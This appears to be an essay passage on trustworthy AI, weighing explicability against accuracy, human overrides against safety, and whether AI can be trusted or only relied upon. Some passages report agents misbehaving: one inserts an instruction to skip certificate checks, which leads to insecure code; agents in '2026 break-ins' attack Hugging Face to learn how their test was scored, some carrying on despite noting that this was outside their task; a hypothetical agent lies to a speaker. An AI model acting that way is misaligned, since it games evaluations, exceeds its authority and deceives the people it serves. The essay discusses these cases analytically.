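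Pursuing better performance can also weaken several requirements at once. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that revise themselves, including the procedures by which they improve. Such changes can invalidate earlier tests and make human oversight less effective. The survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent could rewrite another's instructions. Some tasks used websites that had issued their own security certificates, which led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Tests of the original version would not have predicted this behavior.

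### Explanation against accuracy

In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors, even though nobody can fully explain their results. A hospital that followed the committee's rule might have to give up a system that would save lives.

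Requiring explicability risks making a model less accurate mainly when people demand one simple enough to follow directly. The accountability half of explicability doesn't reduce accuracy, because a hospital can name someone responsible for an opaque model as easily as for a readable one. Using a second program to explain the model's outputs doesn't make the model less accurate either, though the explanations may be wrong.

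The amount of accuracy lost by using a more transparent model varies by task. The Nuffield Foundation report calls it an open empirical question how far anyone must trade transparency for accuracy, and Evite and colleagues cite a study in finance in which some readable models performed excellently with little loss. The loss is plainly large for other tasks, such as translation, where nobody has built a one-page set of rules that performs as well as a large language model.

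A more accurate model may be less safe in use if staff catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, a readable model misjudges 60 and an opaque one misjudges 40. If staff catch none of the opaque model's errors, the readable model does less harm as long as they catch more than 20 of its 60. If they catch 10 of the opaque model's errors, that threshold rises to 30.

Explanations do not always help much. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, highlighting parts of the X-rays barely helped clinicians resist biased advice, though a doctor may find it easier to spot an error in a short list of rules.

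Computational reliabilists think that a reliable process justifies its outputs, so they could use such a count to judge which model's advice deserves belief. The count doesn't measure any value an explanation has for its own sake, for instance to a bereaved family.

### What the public would choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how much people cared about explanations, with 2,475 participants in total. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that the AI in each of 20 real applications was explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only recommended them. Representative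 samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons then gave average ratings of about 3.7.

The researchers then told 84 people about AI that allocated vaccines, sent help after hurricanes, reviewed insurance claims, hired staff or gave standby passengers seats. The participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce. Another 261 people rated explanations for systems that were 60% to 90% accurate. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose but stayed above 3.7.

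The last two studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, were the first to require a trade-off. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, but only modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The preference was stronger when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made participants value explanations more, though in the larger study these conditions barely changed it. The researchers acknowledge that they had defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

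People who had longer to think did not always prefer accuracy to explainability. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the trade-off. They then voted on which of three systems to use for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and making decisions in criminal justice.

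| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors who favoured explanations thought people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations made bias easier to find and correct. The votes may have differed so much because a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to challenge the decision or apply again, while a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment.

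Even in medicine the results conflict. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review, describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). The weights in such surveys depend on the options. If every system on offer is quite accurate, accuracy won't affect people's choices much. The jurors, by contrast, had to give up a lot of either accuracy or explainability to get the other.

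A newer paper, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), compared explanations with other safeguards, including human involvement. It showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The study varied each feature of the systems at random to measure how much that feature changed people's choices.

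| Change to the system | Change in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
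| Gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 points |

Human involvement mattered to participants about as much as the reduction in errors, while an explanation mattered less than half as much. Participants did not value these safeguards more in systems that made more mistakes, as they should have if they valued them only for correcting mistakes. For instance, they valued the right to a human review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. This is consistent with valuing such rights partly for their own sake. But participants were not told how accurate the human reviewers would be, and may have imagined that they would correct most errors.

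People's preferences among AI systems matter for human agency because those who bear a risk have a claim to some say in it, but a popular system is not necessarily trustworthy.

### Overrides that make things worse

Human agency can conflict with safety. If a doctor overrules a correct triage score and the patient dies, the doctor's power to decide made the patient less safe. No technology could remove this conflict entirely. If the doctor could overrule the system only when it was wrong, something else would have to determine when it was wrong, and the decision would no longer be hers.

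The conflict between human agency and safety is a serious problem for people who value human decisions for their own sake. Those who want oversight only as a safeguard can judge it by whether overrides prevent more mistakes than they cause. Suppose a system gives 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong. Doctors correct 20 of the wrong scores but also overrule 40 of the 950 correct ones, so mistakes rise from 50 to 70. To break even, they could overrule only 20 of the correct scores, or about 2%.

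Improving on the system's scores gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 scores are wrong and the doctors still correct 40% of them, they will add more errors than they remove if they overrule more than four of the 990 correct scores, or 0.4%. This may help explain why, in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining people with AI reduced performance most when the AI was better than they were.

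Keeping a dying patient on the ward is usually worse than giving a bed to someone who could have managed without it. The hospital could let any doctor admit a patient against the system's advice, but require a second opinion before refusing a patient the system would admit. Doctors would keep most of their freedom, and fewer overrides would be fatal. When beds run out, though, admitting one patient keeps another out, so an override in either direction can lead to a death.

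It also matters whose life is at risk. Medicine lets competent adults refuse life-saving treatment, and people don't generally call a hospital unsafe for respecting their wishes. Autonomy is a strong reason to give a patient the final say when she declines intensive care against an AI system's advice, because the life she risks is her own. It is a much weaker reason to let a doctor overrule the system, because the doctor risks the patient's life and holds authority for the patient's benefit. Many decisions fall in between. For example, a driver who switches off an autopilot that drives better than she does endangers herself and everyone else on the road.

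Patients might still want the doctor to have that authority. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment wanted a human to judge them, even though this gave the power to the employer's staff rather than to them. They may have thought that a person would show them more respect or take better account of their circumstances. A patient could accept a slightly higher risk for the same reasons, but a hospital shouldn't accept it for patients without asking them.

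### A proof that safe, trusted and general AI is impossible

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. With the ordinary meanings of these words, that would be a disastrous conflict. The proof uses special definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It must either answer correctly or say that it doesn't know.
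- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts famous arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing about the limits of mathematics and computing. In its simplest version, a system called A judges whether computer programs always finish or might run forever. Someone then writes a program, G, that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always finishes, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. The argument then goes as follows:

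1. If A said that G always finishes, G would run forever and A's claim would be false. A safe system never makes false claims, so A cannot say this.
2. A must therefore give some other answer, so G stops.
3. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow these steps and so has a proof that G finishes.
4. A human has now solved a problem that A can never solve, so A is not an AGI.

The third step requires trust, because without the assumption that A is safe, nobody could rule out that A would wrongly approve G, and the human would have no proof.

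An honest person can face a similar difficulty. If someone asks her "Will you answer no to this question?", she cannot truthfully say yes or no. Onlookers can work out that she will stay silent, but they are not cleverer than she is, since the question is about her answer, not theirs. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior to AI.

This result is hard to avoid by improving the system, because if engineers train a new version of A to handle G, someone can write a new program that feeds its own code to the new version. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to planning and to checking whether programs ever do something harmful. They also relax the definition of safety to allow probabilities within 0.25 of the true value. Any such system that always finishes will still abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

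How much the theorem matters depends on its definitions. An AI agent that broke into a company's computers without making a false claim would count as safe, while a doctor who made one mistake in a lifetime would not. The engineering definition of safety requires only that the risk of harm be acceptable. The theorem's definition of AGI is just as strict, because a system fails it if there is even one problem it cannot solve, including one designed to defeat it. Most people would call an AI an AGI if it could do everything a human can except judge programs about itself, and its inability to judge them might never hurt anyone. In a later version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the theorem better.

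Other impossibility results also rule out guaranteed safety, but not acceptable safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that an algorithm could certify a general, self-modifying AI as safe at one moment, but that no algorithm could extend the certification to cover the changes the AI makes to itself. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) found some too specific, or too dependent on hidden assumptions, to apply widely. They concluded that logical impossibility results deny "100%-guarantees for security". Safety engineers don't promise such guarantees for aircraft either. Repeated checks will, however, matter more for an AI that rewrites itself than for one that stays the same.

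### What officials advise

The European guidelines of 2019 ask developers to document their trade-offs, but also hold that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off. According to NIST's framework, organisations can identify a trade-off through measurement, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. The framework advises them to make the decision in a transparent and justifiable way.

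This advice partly answers Reinhardt's complaint that guidelines ignore trade-offs. It would stop a vendor from quietly deciding that 100 patients with a rare disorder should bear most of the risk. But two hospitals could both follow it carefully and still buy different systems.

Whittlestone and colleagues recommend matching the remedy to the kind of conflict. If research might remove the conflict, a hospital can wait for better methods, though patients the current system could have saved may die in the meantime. If the hospital can't wait, or the concepts themselves conflict, somebody has to decide which value comes first. The Nuffield Foundation report warns against leaving this decision to cost-benefit analysis, which can hide controversial value judgements behind numbers. It recommends public deliberation that gives everyone affected a voice and reaches decisions that people can defend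 in public, even if those decisions are imperfect.

Deliberation may not produce a single answer. The Manchester and Coventry juries saw the same materials and presentations, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the one with a partial explanation.

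## Do the four notions amount to trust, or only to reliance?

Some philosophers think that nobody could trust an AI system even if it met all four requirements perfectly. In their view, people can rely on AI, as they rely on a bridge, but can trust only someone capable of betraying them.

### The sceptics' argument

Ryan tests AI against three kinds of account of trust. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, require goodwill. Normative accounts require the trusted party to have a commitment to the person who trusts. Rational accounts require only a sensible prediction that the trusted party will do what is expected. The argument goes as follows:

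1. People who trust someone to do something are confident that she will do it, think her competent, and are vulnerable if she fails. People can be in this position with AI.
2. If she fails them, they may feel betrayed and not just disappointed. Whether that makes sense depends on why she acts as she does.
3. On affective accounts, she must care about them and be moved by the thought that they are counting on her. AI feels nothing, so nothing matters to it.
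4. On normative accounts, she must understand what she owes them and deserve blame if she breaks her commitment. AI can't bear responsibility in this way.
5. On rational accounts, her motives are irrelevant. AI can meet this standard, but so can a lift, and nobody feels betrayed when a lift breaks down. These accounts therefore describe reliance, not trust.
6. So people can rely on AI but can't trust it.

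Ryan concludes that people should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", or drop the phrase altogether.

The appeal to feelings in step 3 may exclude too much, because people also trust hospitals, which have no feelings. Some philosophers reply that trusting a hospital just means trusting the people in it. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, offers a reason for excluding AI that doesn't exclude hospitals. Al argues that trust helps people cope with depending on others only if those others respond to being trusted. A friend who knows that someone is counting on her to collect the children has an extra reason to be on time. Al thinks that animals and institutions could respond to trust, but that narrow AI, which performs only specific tasks, can't. For example, a triage system wouldn't change its scores if someone told it that the night staff were counting on it.

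Step 4 requires more than following instructions. Ryan imagines a man who asks a friend to keep a secret, then reveals that he is holding a kidnapped politician in his basement. The friend should call the police, so she has to judge whether keeping the secret would be right. By contrast, the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani would feel let down but thinks accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its programming left it no alternative.

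Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, also concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. According to Hatherley, relying on someone means predicting that they will act in a certain way, whereas trusting them means judging that they ought to. This distinction separates trust from reliance only if "ought" refers to something owed, as when a patient says that her doctor ought to tell her the truth. People also say that a thermometer ought to show the right temperature, but they mean that it is faulty if it doesn't. Some philosophers, however, do base an AI's obligations on its function.

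The argument depends most on step 5. Mainz, replying to Hatherley, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. Sceptics have to reject every such account, usually on the grounds that a prediction can't explain why people feel betrayed. That is a claim about trust, so someone who thinks trust needn't involve the possibility of betrayal can accept everything the sceptics say about AI and still claim to trust it.

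### Would trust let the makers escape blame?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people shouldn't trust AI even if they could. Durán and Pozzi quote her warning that "malicious actors will attempt to evade liability" for their software by blaming features such as its autonomy. If people describe a triage system's failure as a betrayal of the patient, the vendor can claim to have been betrayed too.

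Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions about simulated drone strikes when an AI had helped. This is some evidence that AI makes people feel less responsible, but it concerns the people who use AI rather than the companies that make it. The help might also have had the same effect if everyone had called the system reliable instead of trustworthy.

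Bryson's warning is a good reason to be suspicious of a company that describes its product as a trusted colleague. But trusting someone doesn't generally excuse the people or institutions responsible for them. Patients trust surgeons, and hospitals are still held responsible for their surgeons' mistakes. The law could likewise hold vendors liable for their software, whether or not patients trust it.

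Another worry, which Durán and Pozzi attribute to DeCamp and Tilburt, is that talk of trusting AI could make people trust doctors less. If patients came to think of trust as confidence in accuracy, a doctor who was less accurate than the software would seem less trustworthy, however much she cared about them. Researchers could test whether patients' ideas will change in this way.

### Asking less of the trusted party

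Some defenders of trust in AI reply that the sceptics demand too much. Starke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intentional machines* that people both can and may trust medical AI. As Durán and Pozzi explain, Starke and colleagues attribute to medical AI a minimal kind of agency that requires no beliefs or desires. They use the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which helps to enforce a rule that the door be kept locked because the owner can't take it out of the lock without locking the door. If even a key can be an agent in this sense, so can an AI system that adapts to its surroundings. Starke and colleagues think people can then assess the system's reliability, its competence and, in a weak sense, its intentions. If a system discriminates, people have less reason to trust its intentions.

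The example of the key does little to support their argument. Residents who find the front door unlocked may blame a neighbour or the locksmith, but they won't feel that the key has wronged them. So even if the key is an agent, that kind of agency isn't enough to make betrayal possible. Any intention it has is that of whoever wanted the door locked. Starke and colleagues partly accept this. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of AI in the diagnosis of rare diseases, quotes them as saying that people may trust a medical system because they trust those who develop and regulate it.

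Lewis and Marsh take the same approach, arguing that denying machines can have agency and intentions is unjustified human exceptionalism. But a sceptic needn't reserve agency and intentions for humans. She can say that anything able to take responsibility could be trusted, whatever it was made of, and that today's triage programs can't take it.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019) defines trust without appealing to agency. On their account, someone has "simple trust" in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some purpose and plans to do so without gathering more information about whether it is suitable. A doctor might begin by comparing a system's recommendations with her own, and at this stage she is only relying on it. Once she is satisfied and stops checking, she has simple trust in it. If she also judges it to be trustworthy, she has what they call "paradigmatic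 trust".

This definition captures one of the main uses of trust. People have too little time to check everything, and trust lets them decide what to stop checking. The definition also describes a danger in human oversight. A doctor who approves every triage score without reading it has simple trust in the system, whether or not the system deserves it.

But the definition seems to count the wrong cases as trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that by this definition Kant's neighbours would trust him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, even if they never thought about his goodwill. The standard example of mere reliance would then count as trust. The definition may also exclude real trust, since a patient can trust her surgeon and still read all her test results. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require monitoring at all. Most people, for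 example, rely on the floor without testing it before each step.

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher with a similar account, accepts this result and says that people do trust the ground and climbers do trust their ropes. Viehoff thinks this is defensible, because the difference between what people keep checking and what they take for granted matters in practice too. A sceptic can agree that the difference matters and still describe taking something for granted as unmonitored reliance. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a 2026 paper on clinicians' use of AI, treats this kind of trust as a "thinner species of reliance" but finds it workable. Ferrario and colleagues have identified a useful category, but their definition doesn't show that people can trust AI the way they trust a friend.

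### Trusting the people behind the system

Another way to answer the sceptics is to agree that machines can't have obligations but argue that the people responsible for them do. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, holds that doctors trust an AI system when they give it discretionary authority, meaning limited authority to answer a medical question, such as how likely a patient is to need intensive care after surgery. They must also expect that it will work well and that it ought to. The people who develop and supply the system are obliged to make sure it does, and doctors trust those people "through the AI application".

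The idea of discretion has won some support. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that an international panel of experts agreed to define trust in health AI as giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. Baier's account of trust between people also included discretion, as in the babysitter case. Nickel's account explains why a doctor might feel wronged, and not just unlucky, when a system fails because its vendor skipped a test.

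Nickel's account applies to much simpler machines as well. The thermostat in an incubator controls when a premature baby is warmed. Nurses leave this to the thermostat, expect it to work, and would rightly be angry with a manufacturer that had cut corners. It seems natural to say that they trust the manufacturer through the thermostat. If so, Nickel has given a good account of trust in technology, but on that account AI is not a special case and people do not trust the machine itself.

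The philosopher Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about trusting or distrusting the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it, a view Durán and Pozzi call reductive. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise describes trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Ryan makes the same point about the auction site eBay, where users rely on the algorithms to show them suitable products but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

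Patients sometimes seem to think this way. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), interviewees' trust in the AI rested on their trust in healthcare professionals, whom they considered skilled and accountable. One man explained his confidence by describing good treatment for a hernia, a knee and a shoulder, none of which involved AI. Interviews like these show how some patients reason, but not how common that reasoning is.

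Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do, so it isn't clear that trust in the system is simply trust in them. This objection isn't decisive, because people can trust a dog's owner to train it and keep it on a lead even though she can't foresee everything it will do. Similarly, a hospital can trust a vendor to test its system, watch for errors and report them promptly. The reductive view is harder to defend when there is nobody suitable to trust. The daredevil whose aircraft runs on anonymous software may rely on that software completely, but she doesn't know whose competence or goodwill she would be trusting. Sutrop could answer that this is why she shouldn't say she trusts the software.

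### Is the word worth keeping?

Zanotti and colleagues think that something would be lost if the imagined hospital adopted Sutrop's view and stopped calling its software trustworthy. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) explains that they treat trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core. Both start from reliability, add an ethical element, and offer some reassurance to people who are vulnerable. The ethical element might be goodwill in a friend, while in an AI system it includes fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. A skin-cancer detector that worked badly on dark skin could be reliable on average without being trustworthy.

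This makes good sense of how officials use the phrase "trustworthy AI", and it avoids attributing feelings to software. But it doesn't refute the sceptics. They deny that AI can have goodwill or commitments, but they have no reason to deny that it can be fair. They could accept every requirement on the list and still ask for a different label, such as "reliable and ethically designed".

The choice between "trust" and "reliance" may still have consequences. Everett and colleagues cite linguistic research suggesting that when people meet a familiar word in an unfamiliar use, they carry over parts of its usual meaning. Someone who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy may therefore assume that it cares about her. But Viehoff observes that if people can't trust AI, they can't distrust it either. A benefit claimant who says she distrusts the system assessing her would then be making the same mistake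 as someone who trusts it. Calling the system unreliable wouldn't express her complaint if it worked as its owners intended and they intended to pay as little as possible. She would have to say that she distrusts the owners, and she may not know who they are.

Viehoff argues that it wouldn't matter much which concept people chose if everyone used the word "trust" in the same way and knew what they meant by it. Philosophers are far from agreeing on a meaning. Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that they were still debating reliance and trust in AI at the end of 2025.

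### Do agents that work for hours change the argument?

Ryan and Al limited their conclusions to narrow AI. They wrote before AI agents could take an open-ended instruction and work on it for hours, so applying their arguments to such agents is an inference.

Donati describes another sceptical argument that applies directly to agents. Fabio Fossa argues that people can betray one another because they choose their own purposes, whereas designers set the purposes of machines, so a machine that fails has only performed badly. Donati thinks this treats sophisticated systems too much like bookshelves and thermostats. A landmine and an autonomous weapon can both kill, but only the autonomous weapon assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. Donati concludes that such systems probably lie somewhere between objects and human agents.

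Suppose someone asks an AI agent to organise a conference and leaves it running overnight. It chooses a venue, pays deposits and writes to possible speakers. Like a babysitter, it has discretion within limits that nobody has fully spelled out. If it attracts one speaker by falsely telling her that another has accepted, the user will say it shouldn't have done that. The user won't mean that it malfunctioned, because the lie may have worked very well. Hatherley's "ought" seems to fit this case better than it fits a triage score, though the user might think that the developer, not the agent, owed the speaker honesty.

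The break-ins of 2026 also give some reason to doubt Fossa's argument. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do. Even if this aim came from their training, that wouldn't be enough to show that it wasn't their own, because people's own aims come partly from their upbringing.

How much this matters depends on the account of trust. It matters little on affective accounts, because working for longer is not evidence of feeling. Al's requirement of responsiveness is harder to apply. A language model can process a message saying that someone is counting on it, and might work differently as a result. But nobody has shown that it would treat the message as a reason to be careful, as a friend would, rather than as more text that alters its output.

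Normative accounts are affected most. Blame usually makes sense when someone understood what she was doing and could have responded to reasons against it. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on, which seems to show understanding, although what a model writes isn't always an accurate account of why it acted. Blame also has a purpose between people because they can apologise, make amends or lose their good name, but it is unclear what any of this would mean for an agent that stops existing when its task ends. Such agents therefore meet more of the conditions for betrayal than a triage program does, but probably not all of them.

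A more modest approach is to treat agents as having intentions because it helps to predict them. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper that draws on this idea, considers this approach rational when a system's behaviour is coherent and directed at goals, but warns that the predictions become fragile if the underlying system isn't stable. This is a difficulty for current agents, which Rabanser and colleagues found often fail at tasks they have just completed. If an agent is honest in one run and deceptive in the next, under the same conditions, there is little point in asking what it intends. Even where the approach works, it supports prediction, which on the sceptics' view is a basis for reliance rather than trust.

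### What people look for when they say they trust AI

Whatever philosophers decide, people do talk about trusting AI, and they don't seem to mean only that it works. Everett and colleagues distinguish "performance trust", which concerns whether a system is competent and reliable, from "moral trust", which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Their review found evidence that both matter:

- A meta-analysis found that people trusted AI more when it performed well and also when they thought it followed rules benevolently.
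- A study of 20 AI systems found that performance was the better indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.
- People disapproved of using autonomous weapons in military strikes largely because they saw them as less moral, although such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers.
- Participants in another study thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

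Researchers may not always have measured trust and reliance separately. One widely used questionnaire includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale, so a high score could reflect either.

People's moral judgements of AI also favour their own interests. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people put more trust in self-driving cars that protected passengers than in those that protected pedestrians, and were less likely to call an AI's decision unjust if they gained from it. Someone who calls a system ethical may partly mean that it serves her interests.

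None of this shows that AI has integrity or goodwill. Everett and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether AI could really take part in a relationship of trust. People who shout at a printer treat it as a social agent, but that doesn't make the printer responsible for its faults. The evidence is a problem for anyone who says that "trust in AI" is nonsense, since ordinary speakers find the phrase meaningful and distinguish it from trust in the moon. But a sceptic can reply that these speakers are using the word loosely, or that they mistake AI for something that can care about them. Surveys can help to establish what people mean by "trust", but not whether a machine has what a particular account of trust requires.

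### Where the four notions fit

If trust adds goodwill or commitment to reliance, then predictability, explicability, human agency and safety mostly do not describe what it adds. They give people reasons to rely on a system, or protect them if it fails.

| Notion | Support for reliance | Possible extra factor | Protection for the person who trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Shows when to rely on the system | None, except on rational accounts | Lets people avoid the cases it handles badly |
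| Explicability | Can reveal faults that tests miss | Accountability identifies someone who can have a commitment | Helps people challenge a decision |
| Human agency | Little directly | Respect for people's choices, if the organisation means it | Lets people refuse, overrule or withdraw |
| Safety | Shows that the risk of relying is acceptable | Concern for people's welfare, if that is the motive | Limits the harm if the system fails |

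Predictability is the notion that most clearly amounts only to reliance, because the better people can predict a system, the less they need to trust it. If staff know that a system scores patients on beta-blockers too low, they can tell when to ignore it, but not whether anyone cares what happens to those patients.

Explicability consists of intelligibility and accountability. Intelligibility mainly supports reliance, although Starke and colleagues think it also gives people reason to trust a system's intentions, in their weak sense of "intentions". Accountability comes closest to supplying what normative accounts require, because it means that a person or organisation has made a commitment and will answer for breaking it. It therefore supports trust in the vendor or the hospital rather than in the system. It is also only a condition for such trust, since a vendor can be fully accountable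 and still have a long record of broken promises.

Human agency and safety protect people whether or not they trust anyone. A patient who can appeal against a decision, or whose doctor can overrule it, has less to lose if her trust is misplaced.

These protections can also be evidence of goodwill. Paying for safety tests that no law requires, or withdrawing a profitable feature because it misleads elderly patients, suggests that a vendor cares about the people who depend on it. A vendor that protects patients only because it fears a fine may protect them just as well for now. But it resembles the employer who treats women well because of the law, and patients would have reason to worry if the law changed.

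## Can one account of trust hold the four together?

Predictability, explicability, human agency and safety give people reasons to rely on a system, and sometimes to trust the people behind it. It is still unclear why these four belong together, or why "trustworthiness" is the right name for them. Some philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a single idea from which all four follow.

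A successful account would explain why each of the four matters when it does, and determine which takes priority when they conflict. It would also exclude some good qualities, since otherwise "trustworthy" becomes the umbrella term that Reinhardt complained about. The claim that everything else presupposes predictability was one attempt at such an account, but it offers little help to someone who must choose between an explanation and a lower death rate.

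Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that a list of the properties that make AI trustworthy would not be enough, even if it sorted every AI system correctly, because it would not explain why explainability was on it and transparency was not. A list might also work only for familiar kinds of AI, and so lead people to trust an unusual system that was not trustworthy.

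### Three systems for one hospital

To compare the accounts, suppose the imagined hospital must choose between three systems for deciding who goes to intensive care. The first is a one-page scoring rule that staff can explain and doctors can overrule. The second is an opaque model that doctors can also overrule. The third is the same model, but doctors have to follow its scores. The hospital tries each system on 1,000 patients.

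| | Readable rule | Opaque model with overrides | Locked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong scores that doctors correct | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct scores that doctors overrule | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Mistakes that remain | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Letting doctors overrule the opaque model adds ten mistakes per 1,000 patients, and replacing it with the readable rule adds another ten. People who care most about explanations will want the readable rule. If all mistakes are equally serious, people who care only about avoiding harm will want an opaque model that doctors can't overrule.

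### What a system is for

Simion and Kelp start with trustworthy people, whom they define as people disposed to meet their obligations. "George is a trustworthy babysitter" means that George is strongly enough disposed to do what babysitters ought to do, such as watching and feeding the children. The context determines which obligations count and how strong the disposition has to be. For example, a doctor's patients may have different duties in mind from the people who run her hospital.

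Nobody knows whether AI could have goodwill or virtues, so Simion and Kelp base its obligations on something it certainly has, a function. A heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't is malfunctioning, though it has no motives. They distinguish two kinds of function:

- A design function comes from what the designer intended. An invention can have one without ever working.
- An etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, people benefited, and this helps to explain why there are still knives.

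When a system's designed function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority. A cancer-detection system whose designer programmed it to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour would work exactly as designed. But cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one would fail to meet its obligations and be untrustworthy.

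Simion and Kelp think Hawley's commitment-based account cannot explain this if an AI's only commitments come from its design. They also imagine a self-driving car that never accepts a request to go anywhere. It never breaks a commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

They then derive the items on the usual lists. An AI should be safe, just and human-centred insofar as these qualities are part of the way of working that explains why such systems continue to exist. Whether it should be explainable depends on the kind of system. A credit-scoring system has an obligation to be explainable because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their credit score. A cancer-diagnosis system owes patients much less explanation, because explanation is meant to produce understanding, and most patients would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however fully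 it was explained.

This improves on a fixed list because it gives a reason why requirements should differ between systems. But the cancer example is less convincing for doctors than for patients, because doctors could understand an explanation and use it to find a fault, as researchers did with the model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk.

In the hospital, the account seems to favour the locked model. If triage systems exist because they get the sickest patients into intensive care, the locked model fulfils that function best. Explanations and overrides would be obligations only if they helped to explain why hospitals kept using such systems. Perhaps they did, because hospitals abandoned earlier tools that doctors couldn't question, or perhaps hospitals kept the tools that saved the most money. It would be strange if a system's obligations to today's patients depended on why hospitals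 bought software in the past. A completely new kind of system has no such history, so we can judge it only by its design function, and a badly designed system could again count as trustworthy.

### Which functions create obligations?

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can create obligations but asks which functions count. The function of a cancer-detection system is to represent the world accurately, while that of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue. Researchers have linked the recommender to the spread of conspiracy theories. If every function counts, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as people keep watching. If only accurate representation counts, the recommender isn't trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system whose function is to write useful programs. Carter sees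 nothing in the account that would separate AlphaCode from the recommender.

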